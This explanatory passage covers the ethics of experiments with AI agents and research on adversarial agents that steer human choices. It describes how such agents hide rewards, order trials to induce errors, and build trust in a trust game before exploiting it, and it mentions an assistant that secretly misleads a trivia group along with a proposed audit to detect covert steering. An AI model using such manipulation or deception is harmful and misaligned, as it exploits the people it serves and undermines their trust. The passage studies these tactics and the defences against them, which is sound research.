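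It is harder to decide what participants should be told about the AI. McKee argues that some may not want to help develop AI at all, so researchers should let them decide whether to do so. The flower-field instructions described an "investment game" with a "manager", though the consent form may have said more. The researchers also deliberately told players less about the trained agent's behaviour than about the simple rule's. Mutzner and colleagues told some participants that a bot was human. They could hardly have tested the label's effect otherwise, and they debriefed participants at the end, as McKee advises. Deception also creates a scientific problem if participants doubt what they are told, and 44 of the 236 in this study said they had doubted the description of their group.

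The right to leave is awkward in a group game. When one of Mutzner and colleagues' participants left, the software ended the game for the whole group, and the others received only their fixed fee. Of the 310 people who began, 64 didn't finish the public goods game. If one departure ended each of the lost games, about 7% of participants left, and twice as many others lost their game and their bonus. A participant who knew this might feel obliged to stay. The replacement bot in the flower field avoids this problem, but it plays at random, and the researchers then have to discard the game.

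### Steering people towards someone else's goal

Agents trained on virtual players can have goals that aren't good for the people they later interact with. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used the same method to train agents that exploit weaknesses in how people choose.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and sometimes received a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the whole task while trying to make people choose one particular side. The 157 participants chose that side 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% one might expect when both sides are assigned the same number of rewards.

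Simulations show that the agent first rewarded its preferred side several times in a row. Once the person had settled there, it placed rewards on the other side, where the person was unlikely to find them. People who tried the other side and got nothing tended to switch back on the next turn, so the agent put a reward on the other side just as they left it. It used up its quota of 25 without letting people discover that the other side had rewards too.

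An agent trained on a better model of people is better at steering them, whether the aim is to fill a shared field or to hide a reward. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one agent on a model built from human records and another on a standard formula for trial-and-error learning. When both were tested against the model of people, the first got its preferred choice 76.4% of the time and the second 58.1%.

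A second agent could change only the order of the trials. People had to press a key when they saw one shape and not press it when they saw another, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. By arranging when the rare shape appeared, the agent raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7. The effect is small, but the agent had no access to people's responses.

The third task was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, a person receives 20 units and decides how many to invest. The agent gets three times that amount and chooses how much to send back. The researchers trained two agents on the same records of 232 people and gave them different goals. If $I_t$ is the investment in round $t$ and $B_t$ the amount sent back, the first agent maximised its own earnings,

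$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}(3I_t-B_t),$$

while the second tried to make the absolute difference between the two players' total earnings as small as possible.

Both agents achieved their goals with new participants. The selfish agent, which played with 209 people, earned more than the fair agent or one that repaid at random. It repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it sent back up to 75% to encourage them. The fair agent played with 155 people and left a smaller gap in earnings than the other two. If a person invested 10 units, it typically returned about a third of the resulting 30, leaving both with roughly 20 at the end of the round.

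People would struggle to tell the two agents apart from their first few moves, since both were generous at the start to build trust. The sums were tiny. Participants received 40 cents plus a cent per unit, and an investor who became suspicious could keep all 20 units in every round. But people with something to lose might not notice in time that an agent's behaviour had changed. When Anwar and Georgalos estimated how participants played with GPT-5.2 after chatting in every round, the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally, though cooperation failed in too few rounds for them to clearly separate this from more cautious strategies. An unconditional cooperator would be easy to exploit for a partner that talked well and had the selfish agent's goal.

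Later work has moved in that direction. In *Learning to Lie*, three people answer trivia questions with an AI assistant that is secretly working against them. The assistant learns a model of how their trust in it changes and uses it to push the group towards bad decisions. As a defence, *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes an audit to detect whether a system is using rewards to covertly steer its users. Such an audit would presumably need records of who received which reward and when, which are held by the company that runs the system.
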